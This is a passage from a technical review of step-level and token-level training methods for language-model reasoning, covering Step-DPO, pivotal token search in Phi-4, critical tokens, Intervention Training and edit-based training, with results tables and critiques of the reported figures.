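A score near 55% on this test has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smallest model's gain could be mostly chance, but the gains for the two largest models are too big for that. With only 5,000 pairs, training on step pairs raised Qwen2-72B's score to 64.1%, and whole-solution DPO raised it to 62.5%.

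Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, tested two of the released 7-billion-parameter models and trained two others of similar size with the published code and data. Training on step pairs changed the models' MATH scores by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. On two sets of problems unlike the training data, it lowered the score in five of eight comparisons and raised it in two. Those sets are small (385 and 272 problems), and Xu and colleagues didn't test the large models, which had gained the most.

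Their own method trains on whole solutions but weights each step using a reward model's estimate of whether it is correct. It beat Step-DPO on MATH by 0.3 to 3.2 points for all four models, although it also used different pairs. Limiting the loss to the first wrong step may therefore discard useful information. Without the weights, whole-solution DPO reduced Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0%, but it had slightly improved the same model in Lai and colleagues' experiment, so its effect evidently depends a lot on the training setup.

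### Who should write the correct step

Lai and colleagues say that a model learns more from its own correct steps than from steps written by people or GPT-4. They compared the model's own steps only with GPT-4's, and only on Qwen2-7B. Accuracy on MATH was 55.1% after training on GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% after training on the model's own steps. The difference is 35 problems out of 5,000, about one standard error, so it is weak support for a general rule.

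Their explanation, like the one Yang and colleagues later gave for image descriptions, is that GPT-4's wording is too improbable under the model for DPO to teach it well. But the model's own step also comes from a continuation in which it reached the right answer, while a correct step by GPT-4 can start an approach that the smaller model is unable to finish.

### Searching for a pivotal token

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes preference pairs made of single tokens. Microsoft built these pairs for Phi-4, its 14-billion-parameter model, using a method called pivotal token search. The method has the model finish an answer many times from a given point to estimate its chance of reaching a correct answer from there. A token is pivotal if it changes that chance by more than a set threshold.

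Suppose a model writes an incorrect eight-token solution to an equation with a fraction on each side. The numbers are invented.

| Tokens written so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the search goes as follows:

1. Over the whole solution, the chance falls from 0.50 to 0, so the search splits the solution in half.
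2. Over tokens 1–4 it changes by only 0.01, so the search drops that half. Over tokens 5–8 it falls by 0.49, so the search splits again.
3. Over tokens 7–8 it falls by 0.15, which is below the threshold. Over tokens 5–6 it falls by 0.34.
4. Token 5 changes the chance by 0.01 and token 6 by 0.33, so token 6 is pivotal.

The search had to estimate the chance at only four points (after 0, 4, 5 and 6 tokens), since the finished solution is known to be wrong and needs no estimate. The search can miss a pivotal token if a rise and a fall in the same segment cancel out.

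The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. With $s$ for the text so far and $P$ for the chance of success,

$$P(s) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid s)\, P(s, t).$$

If token 6 was "multiply", with a probability of 0.5, and the model would otherwise have written "cross", then "cross" must lead to success 81% of the time. This follows from the 15% success rate after "multiply" and the 48% success rate before token 6, since 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.48. The training prompt is the problem plus the first five tokens, the preferred answer is "cross" and the rejected answer is "multiply". If DPO raises the probability of "cross" to 0.8, the chance of success at this point rises from 0.48 to 0.68.

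Neither word is an error. Abdin and colleagues give a similar pair, in which the model either multiplies both sides by each denominator in turn or cross-multiplies. Both methods are valid, but the model is more likely to get the right answer by cross-multiplying. Many pivotal tokens are choices between valid options, so a person looking for mistakes would overlook them.

The same average limits which tokens can be pivotal. A token that the model writes with probability $p$ can change the chance of success by at most $1-p$, so a change of 0.2 requires a token with a probability of 0.8 or less, which leaves at least 0.2 for the alternatives. Abdin and colleagues also take both tokens in a pair from the model's own samples, so the preferred token is usually one the model might well have written.

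### What a whole solution would teach

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with whole-answer pairs using GPT-4o's solution to a MATH problem that it had a 31% chance of solving at the start. At one point it wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of the more likely "product", and this greatly raised its chance of success. Later it wrote "(a", which had a probability of 0.12, instead of the more likely "(b", and this greatly lowered its chance of success.

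If this solution were the preferred answer in an ordinary pair, DPO would reinforce both tokens. The push on the logits is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 1.38 for "negative" and 1.76 for "(a", so the harmful choice, "(a", would get the stronger push. The solution also contains many tokens that are less probable than "negative" but hardly affect success, and these add noise to the gradient.

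A single-token pair avoids both problems, but training on it can still cause likelihood displacement, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-word answers. Estimating the chance of success doesn't detect this displacement.

### Results for Phi-4

The developers made about 250,000 pairs, mostly by pivotal token search. Around 133,000 came from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from programming. After a first round of DPO on these, they ran a second round on about 840,000 ordinary pairs, using answers generated by GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Phi-4 and judged by GPT-4o. They also tried the second round without the first.

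| Test | SFT only | Single-token round | Whole-answer round | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

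The single-token round did better than the whole-answer round on the first four tests but worse on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model is also the judge. Single-token pairs still added nearly 10 points on Arena-Hard, which is surprising because almost none of those pairs came from open-ended chat.

However, the two rounds differed in more than the length of the pairs. They also used different prompts, authors and ways of deciding which answer was better, and the single-token round had far more mathematics. The results show that single-token pairs can improve a strong model, but testing whether they beat whole-answer pairs would require building both kinds from the same samples.

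### Replacing one token in a failed solution

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, studied how much a single token matters in a wrong solution. They took 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to MATH problems, and had the model finish each solution 64 times from every token. They define the critical token as the first one from which all 64 attempts fail, provided that the success rate stays below 5% after every later token. They found such a token in 199 of the 200 solutions.

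They then banned the critical token, made the model choose another in its place, and let it continue. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 64 attempts succeeded on more than 90% of the problems. In their example, a solution containing "owed" always failed, but using "paid" in the same place often led to the right answer.

Part of this contrast comes from the definition, because Lin and colleagues selected tokens after which every attempt had failed. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) compares critical tokens with random ones, which is more informative, in 100 wrong solutions to MATH problems. It identifies critical tokens by rephrasing the problem, and replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens.

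In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the token that people had marked as the error. For MATH it usually came before the marked error, which suggests that the model had already chosen an approach that would fail. When it came after, the model could presumably still have recovered for a while after making the error. An editor who corrects only the visible mistake may therefore leave the critical token in place.

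### Later findings about such tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, object that a fixed threshold ignores sampling noise. If the true chance of success is 0.5, two estimates from 64 samples each will differ by more than 0.2 about 2% of the time, so a long solution checked token by token will produce several false alarms. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance falls from $\hat p_{t-1}$ to $\hat p_t$ by more than

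$$0.1 + 1.645 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples at each position. For the fall from 0.48 to 0.15 in the example above, with 64 samples, the threshold is 0.23, so "multiply" counts as a cliff.

They tested seven models on 230 problems. For wrong solutions with a cliff, they drew new samples from just before and just after the first cliff. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts from before the cliff and 23% from after it. Because these samples were new, the gap can't be due entirely to how the researchers selected the tokens.

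Of the 358 solutions that contained a cliff, 32% still reached the right answer. In one of Qwen3-4B's solutions, the chance of success fell to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

Ko and colleagues also trained models with DPO on single-token pairs at cliffs. Accuracy improved more when the model had been unsure about the token than when it had been almost certain of it. They suggest that near-certain choices are hard to change. But by the averaging argument above, a token with a probability above 0.99 can't truly lower the chance of success by more than 0.01. Most of these "deterministic" cliffs, which make up 48% of all cliffs for Qwen3-8B, are therefore probably false positives caused by noise, and a model would have little to learn from them.

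*GPO* (2025) connects such pairs with reinforcement learning. It proves that, under idealised conditions, DPO on single-step pairs gives the same policy as imitating the model's own samples with each step weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much the step raises the expected reward. "Cross" raises the chance of success by 0.33, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its weight would be 27 times that of a step that makes no difference. In the paper's experiments, DPO that starts from critical steps beat plain DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by 1 to 7 points.

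### The cost of repeated sampling

Estimating the chance of success after every token is expensive. If a solution has $L$ tokens, a new attempt from position $t$ has to generate about $L-t$ more. With $N$ attempts at each position, the total is about

$$N \times \frac{L^2}{2}.$$

Lin and colleagues needed an average of 581,425 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH solution. With 64 attempts from each token, those totals correspond to solutions of about 135 and 490 tokens. Current reasoning models often write 20,000-token solutions, and each of those would take about 13 billion extra tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours on 1,610 solutions, or 2.5 GPU-hours each, even though they stopped early on hopeless ones.

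Pivotal token search requires much less computation. If a 500-token solution has one pivotal token, the search needs estimates at about 10 positions instead of 500. With 64 attempts at each position, it generates roughly 160,000 tokens instead of 8 million.

For training, Lin and colleagues replaced the sampling with an estimate from two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on correct solutions and one on common wrong ones. A token is suspect if the second copy gives it a high probability and the first doesn't. Their loss, cDPO, gives suspect tokens more weight in the rejected solution and applies no token weights to the preferred one. Three models trained with cDPO averaged 77.2% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for DPO with an added SFT term and at most 71.3% for plain DPO. Because the pairs were still whole solutions, the result supports targeting the tokens that cause failure but doesn't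 test pairs with a shared opening.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) uses a trained critic, a model that directly estimates the chance of success. In two wrong solutions shown in the paper, the estimate falls at the faulty formula or equation, before the final answer.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, is a signal that takes even less compute. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on whole solutions but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two years of the AIME mathematics competition than when trained on all tokens. The restriction made little difference for Qwen3-8B.

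A model can be unsure which token to write even when the choice doesn't matter, so high entropy alone doesn't identify the important tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model unsure whether to write "company" or "company's", a choice that is picked out by measuring entropy but not by repeated sampling. The methods also pick out different kinds of token. Wang and colleagues' high-entropy tokens were often connecting words such as "however" and "suppose", while *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide where to branch, mostly found digits, variables and operators.

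### Why the answers have to be checkable

All the sampling methods need a quick and reliable way to grade thousands of finished answers. Mathematics problems have known answers, and programs can be run against tests, but open-ended requests and image descriptions usually have no such check. A reward model could score the samples instead, but the search would then find the tokens that change the reward model's score, and those tokens might be harmless choices of style.

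Even a known answer is an imperfect check, because a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time. More than half of Phi-4's pairs came from multiple-choice questions. Step-DPO needs far fewer samples because GPT-4 or a person finds the wrong step, but it still relies on known answers to select the solutions and the preferred steps.

Building these pairs also requires the model to succeed some of the time. Abdin and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in 20% to 80% of attempts, because pivotal tokens are rare in answers to very easy and very hard questions. If every continuation from a correct opening fails, the correction has to come from another source.

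## A model that corrects its own first mistake

Like resampling from just before an error, outcome-reward reinforcement learning needs some of a model's attempts to succeed. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average reward for the same problem,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j,$$

and makes all the tokens of that attempt more or less likely according to $A_i$. If all $n$ attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

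Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, get around this with a reference solution, usually written by a person. In their method, Intervention Training (InT), a model compares its failed solution with the reference, finds its first wrong step and writes one replacement step. The researchers use SFT to train the model to imitate the replacement, then run ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't use preference pairs at any stage, so the wrong step loses probability only because its replacement gains some.

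### How the model writes the correction

The main experiments use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, as both student and editor. Its instructions cast it as a mathematics teacher who has a reference solution and a student's failed attempt, split into numbered steps. It then does three things:

1. It checks each step of the attempt against the reference solution.
2. It picks the first critical error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference that later steps don't put right.
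3. It writes a step to insert at that point, in the student's voice, that sketches the way forward without giving the answer.

The researchers discard any replacement step that contains the final answer, but a step can still reveal a lot without stating it. One problem in their appendix is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The student's attempt relies on the false claim that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat. The replacement step includes a suggestion to use only 0s and 1s, the name of a suitable sequence, and the fact that this sequence has exactly $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$. The student then only has to add 1 to 2,025 to get the answer, 2,026, yet the step passed the model's own check for leaks.

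### What the edit does before any training

Yang and colleagues also tested the edits on their own, without changing the model's parameters. They took 334 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH dataset that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and had it continue from several starting points. In the table, "opening" means the part of the failed solution before the first error.

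| Starting point | Editor | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | | 40 | 0.0984 |
| Opening | | 31 | 0.0726 |
| Opening and original wrong step | | 29 | 0.0713 |
| Opening and replacement step | Same model, with reference solution | 80 | 1.56 |
| Opening and replacement step | Same model, no reference solution | 47 | 0.171 |
| Opening and replacement step | Qwen3-4B, with reference solution | 73 | 2.65 |
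| Opening and replacement step | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with reference solution | 101 | 2.87 |

Replacing the wrong step raised the number of solved problems from 29 to 80 and the success rate from 0.0713% to 1.56%, a factor of 22. Starting again (the first row) is a stricter baseline, because a model can always do that after a failed solution, and it solved 40 problems.

The success rates in the table don't fit the stated number of attempts, which is 32 per problem, or 10,688 in all. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes, or 0.27% of attempts, which is nearly four times the reported rate. The figures would fit 128 attempts per problem. If there were only 32, the edit raised the success rate by at most a factor of six.

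Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution. Without it, the model's edits solved only 7 more problems than starting again did, compared with 40 more when it had the reference. A larger, 30-billion-parameter editor from the same family solved another 21. Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size trained mainly for reasoning, often ignored the required format or started solving the problem itself, which left some problems without a usable edit. Yang and colleagues conclude that following instructions is critical for an editor. But Qwen3-4B's edits led to success more often overall, so its usable edits were probably better.

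Finding the error did not help by itself. When the model kept its opening and tried again from just before the mistake, it solved 31 problems, fewer than from scratch. Finding the error did help in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the student was e3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the errors and wrote the edits. On 235 DeepScaleR problems, the student solved 98 from scratch, 120 when it started from just before the error, and 145 when it was also given the replacement step. Finding the error thus accounted for nearly half of the total gain. It may have helped here because Gemini found errors more reliably or because the problems were easier for the student. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also reports higher accuracy after deleting a failed line of reasoning and letting the model continue without replacing it.

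Yang and colleagues also compared edits with hints, which are opening passages from the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 18 with edits, 11 with hints and 25 with the two together. The comparison is unfair to hints, because the researchers had chosen problems that 16 attempts with hints had already failed to solve. The combined result is more informative, because it suggests that a hint at the start and a correction in the middle help with different difficulties.

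### Which parts to train on

An edited solution consists of the model's own opening, the replacement step, and the model's continuation. Yang and colleagues tried SFT on different combinations of these parts, again with 235 problems from DeepScaleR. The filter in the table keeps an edit only if at least one of 32 continuations reaches the right answer.

| Text used for SFT | Filter | Problems solved | Successful attempts (%) |
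|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and replacement step | yes | 202 | 7.71 |
| Opening and replacement step | no | 196 | 5.06 |
| Replacement step only | yes | 162 | 2.87 |
| Opening, replacement step and continuation | yes | 111 | 2.31 |

(The row labels in the paper could mean that each row adds a change to the row above, but its text compares every row with the first, and the table here follows the text.)

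Training on the opening as well as the replacement solved 40 more problems than training on the replacement alone. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the replacement is useful only after the opening for which the model wrote it. If training doesn't reinforce that opening, the model may start differently next time and make a different mistake. With $\tilde y$ for the replacement step and $t^*$ for its position, the loss they settled on is

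$$-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x, y_{<t^*}) \;-\; \sum_{t<t^*} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

(The formula printed in the paper runs one step further and includes the wrong step, which the algorithm leaves out.)

The opening may also help in another way. For text that the original model wrote, the average SFT loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{constant},$$

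so training a model on its own text penalises it for moving away from where it started. This holds only roughly here, since the openings all come from failed solutions and there is only one per problem. Still, the second term of the loss probably works partly as an anchor while the first teaches the correction. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* uses a more explicit version of this arrangement, with the imitation loss on the edited words alone and a KL penalty on the text between edits.

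Adding the continuation nearly halved the number of problems solved, although the model wrote the continuation too and it led to the right answer. Yang and colleagues had expected it to narrow the range of solutions that the model would explore in later reinforcement learning. But these figures come from before reinforcement learning, so the harm must start earlier. Part of the cause could be that the continuation dilutes the correction. Replacement steps are usually under 200 tokens and whole solutions average nearly 7,000, so the correction makes up less than 3% of a complete solution. But including the opening helped, even though a long opening also dilutes the correction.

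The table probably comes from the earlier experiments with e3-1.7B, because it has the same number of problems as those experiments and DeepScaleR isn't among the sources of the main training set. If so, the untrained model had already solved 98 of these problems, and SFT on complete corrected solutions added only 13.

### One new step or a whole new solution

For the main experiment, the researchers collected about 4,500 problems that the model almost never solved and kept the 1,076 for which an edit led to at least one correct answer. They compared SFT on these edits with SFT on three other kinds of text:

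- Self-reflections, in which the same model sees the same reference solution and its own failed attempt but rewrites the entire solution.
- The reference solutions themselves, by people or Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, with its private reasoning and its final write-up tested separately.

The original model assigned the highest probability to the text used for InT, followed by the self-reflections, the DeepSeek-R1 text and the reference solutions. Performance after SFT followed much the same order. Yang and colleagues measured it by pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. InT had the highest pass@$k$ at every $k$ they tried, on both training and test problems. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish that the higher probability caused the better performance.

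The likelihood measure also favours InT because it averages over tokens, so InT's text can be likely overall even when the correction itself isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 3,000-token opening has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and a 200-token replacement step averages −1.5, about as improbable as an official solution. The average over both is −0.375, similar to the model's ordinary text.

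After SFT, the model gave replacement steps a higher probability than before, including steps for test problems it hadn't trained on. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to correct itself. Part of the rise could come from the model learning the steps' style, since they are written in a similar way. The step about the infinite sequence includes the question "Can you think of a way to construct such a sequence?", which few students would write in a solution.

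SFT on the less likely texts also raised the model's entropy, while InT left it close to the original level. If the model gives its own next word a probability of 0.95 and the reference solution's word 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. Training that moves both probabilities to 0.5 raises the entropy to 0.69. The model then picks between the two words at random, and over thousands of tokens it will often switch between incompatible ways of reasoning. Further training would lower the entropy again, but only by replacing the model's way of reasoning with the reference solution's.

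Wang and colleagues' work on high-entropy tokens instead describes SFT as lowering entropy at the points where a solution can branch. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of training. InT's SFT stage was short, with about 70 updates at a low learning rate, and a similar schedule for the other texts would have stopped while entropy was still high. Higher entropy is also not the same as useful exploration. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding entropy during SFT rewards added noise as well as valid new lines of reasoning, and can make training unstable.

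### Results after reinforcement learning

Each model was then trained with GRPO for 400 steps. The table gives percentage accuracy for single attempts on IMO-AnswerBench and the November 2025 HMMT competition, and for the best of eight attempts on AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist. The last column gives the average reward on the training problems.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average of the four | Training problems |
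|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.1 | 5.53 |
| RL only | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 32.0 | 13.47 |
| RL with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.9 | 23.06 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.2 | 19.07 |
| SFT on self-reflections, then RL | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.7 | 23.19 |
| InT, then RL | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.9 | 28.83 |

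InT followed by reinforcement learning raised the score on IMO-AnswerBench by 13.94 points. Reinforcement learning alone raised it by 11.78, so the edits added 2.16. The test has only 40 problems, so going from never solving one problem to always solving it adds 2.5 points, more than the edits did. Those 40 problems also come from the same benchmark as 360 problems in the training pool. The paper highlights that the trained model beat gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model that scored 23.36%, but reinforcement learning without the edits had already reached that level.

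The paper reports averages of 33.72 for InT and 28.26 for reinforcement learning alone, a gap of more than 5 points, but these include the training problems. On the four tests, the average gap is 3.0 points. InT was ahead on all four, by 1 to 5.5 points, which is stronger evidence of a real advantage than the IMO-AnswerBench result alone. The row for hints is harder to interpret because that model was trained on a different dataset.

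SFT on whole solutions before reinforcement learning gave worse results than reinforcement learning alone. On the four tests, models that started from self-reflections scored 3.3 points lower, and those that started from reference solutions scored 10.8 points lower, below even the untrained model. Both beat reinforcement learning alone by a wide margin on the training problems, so they had learned something about those problems that didn't carry over to new ones.

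### What accounts for the gain

InT differs from reinforcement learning alone in at least three ways: it uses information from the reference solution, directs training at a particular step, and keeps most of the training text in the model's own words.

Edits made without a reference solution show that the reference clearly matters for problems the model almost never solves. It is less useful when the model could recover unaided. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models chose how to continue from solutions that contained an error. Seeing the reference solution raised the success rate of the chosen continuations from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which succeeded about 74% and 80% of the time without it.

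The information in the edits does not fully explain their advantage, since the self-reflections and reference solutions contained at least as much of it and led to worse test results. A likely reason is what Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, call a rationalization shortcut, where a model that can see the result forces its derivation to reach it without justifying the steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed in all of 32 attempts. SFT on human solutions made the model worse, as did SFT on solutions it wrote after seeing only the final answer. They got better results by having the model expand the full human solution, then penalising words that it favoured mainly when it could see isolated intermediate results. A single replacement step has room for far fewer such shortcuts than a whole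 rewritten solution.

This also suggests that distribution shift isn't the whole explanation. If only likelihood under the model mattered, solutions in the model's own words should have been good training text.

The cleanest evidence on credit assignment comes from *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), because its method uses neither a reference solution nor a written correction. The model identifies what it judges to be the first wrong step in its failed solution and makes several new attempts from just before that step. Reinforcement learning then trains the model only on the new text. The researchers compared this method with ordinary GRPO and with restarting from a random step, using eight attempts per problem in every case. Restarting from the suspected error gave the best result on 7 of 10 tests for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and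 6 of 10 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO. On programming problems, restarting from the suspected error reached the same pass rate two to three times as fast as either alternative.

Success also depended on how accurately the model located its first error. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, judged that about half of the restarts came too late and kept the error. At least one of four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the opening contained no error and in 16.3% when it did. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives a related reason to cut a solution before its first error: a teacher that supervises the text after a mistake can't correct the mistake and may reinforce it.

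But credit assignment alone has limits. Samanta and colleagues' Qwen model scored 25.5% on olympiad problems like the ones it trained on, compared with 26.0% before training. Its largest gains were on commonsense and science questions. On Yang and colleagues' 334 problems, returning to the point of the error without new information didn't help.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two ways of giving a model extra information. A student model learned to match the predictions of a copy of itself that saw either the reference solution or a critic's step-by-step comments on the student's own attempt. The comments worked better by 5.27 points. They changed the copy's predictions mainly where the student's reasoning failed, whereas the reference solution changed them everywhere, even in correct steps, because a different derivation uses different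 words. Local feedback therefore both improves credit assignment and reduces distribution shift, which is why the two effects are hard to separate in InT.

Yang and colleagues' early experiments with e3-1.7B come closest to separating the effect of correcting a single step from the effect of who writes the correction, since Gemini wrote both the single steps and the full solutions used for comparison. The work first appeared in 2025 as *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, before the model wrote its own corrections. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on single steps solved 23.6% of held-out hard problems within eight attempts, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on full solutions and 15.9% for reinforcement learning alone. On seven competition sets, it was ahead by about 2 points on average. A correction in another model's words evidently did little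 harm when the text before it was the student's own. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning for the model trained on single steps used 64 hard problems, while the other two used 1,216, most of them easier.

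## Training only on the edited words

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues describe edit-based training, which makes smaller edits than InT and applies the loss to fewer tokens. It changes one or two tokens at a time and applies the imitation loss only to those tokens. Their experiments also include a comparison that most work on edits lacks, in which two models train on the same text, with the loss covering all of it for one model and only the edits for the other.

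### Instructions about how to reason

Edit-based training aims to make a model follow instructions about the reasoning it writes before its answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main test, which has 300 questions, mostly on mathematics and science. Each is paired with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas. Programs check whether the model complied. On average, six open reasoning models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the visible response, but only 15.6% when it applied to their reasoning.

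Kwon and colleagues also tried SFT on whole traces, the full text of a model's reasoning. They rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's own traces to follow the six instructions, using scripts for four and GPT-4o for the other two, and trained the model on the rewritten traces. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%. More training raised it to 44%, but the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 68%.

### The editing loop

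Yakovleva and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They built each training example in a loop:

1. The model responds to a question that comes with one of the six instructions.
2. An editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and proposes a replacement.
3. The researchers insert only the first token of the replacement that differs from the original. If the model would then return to its original next token, they insert another, and so on until it takes a different path.
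4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks the continuation.

The loop ends when the trace complies, and the researchers discard traces that still don't comply after ten rounds. The average edit is shorter than two tokens.

In one example, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the opening with Chinese, a little at a time, until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then writes its answer in Chinese too, and one last edit switches it to English.

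The size of an edit therefore depends on how much text it takes to redirect the model. Tiny edits work for these instructions because Qwen3 can already write in Chinese or in capitals, and the edit only has to get it started. Fixing a gap in a proof would probably take a longer edit.

Scripts handle capitals, commas, word limits and the start of JSON formatting, while GPT-5 handles languages, disclaimers and malformed JSON. For word limits, the script ends the reasoning when it gets too long. It also makes the model continue if it stops before using a fifth of the limit, so the model can't learn to comply by barely reasoning.

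In InT, Yang and colleagues correct one step using a reference solution. Yakovleva and colleagues list three ways edit-based training differs: it checks the trace against the user's instruction instead of a reference solution, it can correct a trace several times, and it can keep making new edits as the model changes.

### How much weight the edits get

Let $E$ be the set of edited tokens in a trace and $C$ the set of tokens that the model wrote after a correction. The loss is

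$$-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the policy and those of the original model at position $t$. The first term teaches the edits. The second discourages other changes.

Suppose a trace has 4 edited tokens and 996 tokens that the model wrote after the edits. In ordinary SFT, every token has the same weight, so the edits get 0.4% of the total weight. Here the edits get half of the total weight, so each edited token counts about 250 times as much as any other token. RLHF-V weighted a changed token only 5 times as much as an unchanged one.

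The other 99.6% of the weight in SFT goes to text the model wrote itself, which mostly keeps the model near its starting point, as the openings did in InT. Yakovleva and colleagues make the same point about their SFT baseline. But they sampled the traces at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, so SFT on them also narrows the model's predictions somewhat, which the KL term doesn't do.

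InT trains on the model's opening and the correction but not on the continuation. *CausalOPD* (2026) leaves the opening out of the loss and trains on the repaired step and its continuation.

### The same traces with two losses

The researchers compared six versions of the model, including the untrained one. "Offline" means they made all the edits before training, and "online" means they kept making new edits from the current model's mistakes. SFT on edited traces uses the same text as the offline version. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs per method.

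| Training | ReasonIF | New prompts | Unseen instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on edited traces, all tokens | 40.3 | 57.1 | 5 | 61 |
| Edits only, offline | 87 | 96.6 | 68.4 | 57 |
| Edits only, online | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |
| GRPO, rewarded for compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| SFT on GPT-5's traces | 92 | 96.8 | 63 | 43 |

The first three columns show how often the reasoning followed the instruction. The new prompts come from another dataset but use the same six instructions. The unseen instructions ask the model to put a draft answer between tags, to divide its reasoning into four labeled sections, or to compare two approaches before choosing one. The last column shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems without any instruction about reasoning, which tests whether training made the model worse at mathematics.

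Restricting the loss to the edited words raised compliance on ReasonIF from 40.3% to 87%. Both models were trained on the same corrections in the same contexts, so better data or a better editor can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that results depend on which words the loss covers.

The result was less uniform for Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Compliance was 50% with SFT on edited traces and 79% when the loss was applied only to the edits, but the edit-only version did worse at writing in capitals (29% against 36%).

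### The KL term as a confound

The two methods also differ in that the SFT baseline has no separate KL term, so Yakovleva and colleagues repeated the offline version without that term.

| Training | ReasonIF | New prompts | Unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on edited traces, all tokens | 40.3 | 57.1 | 5 |
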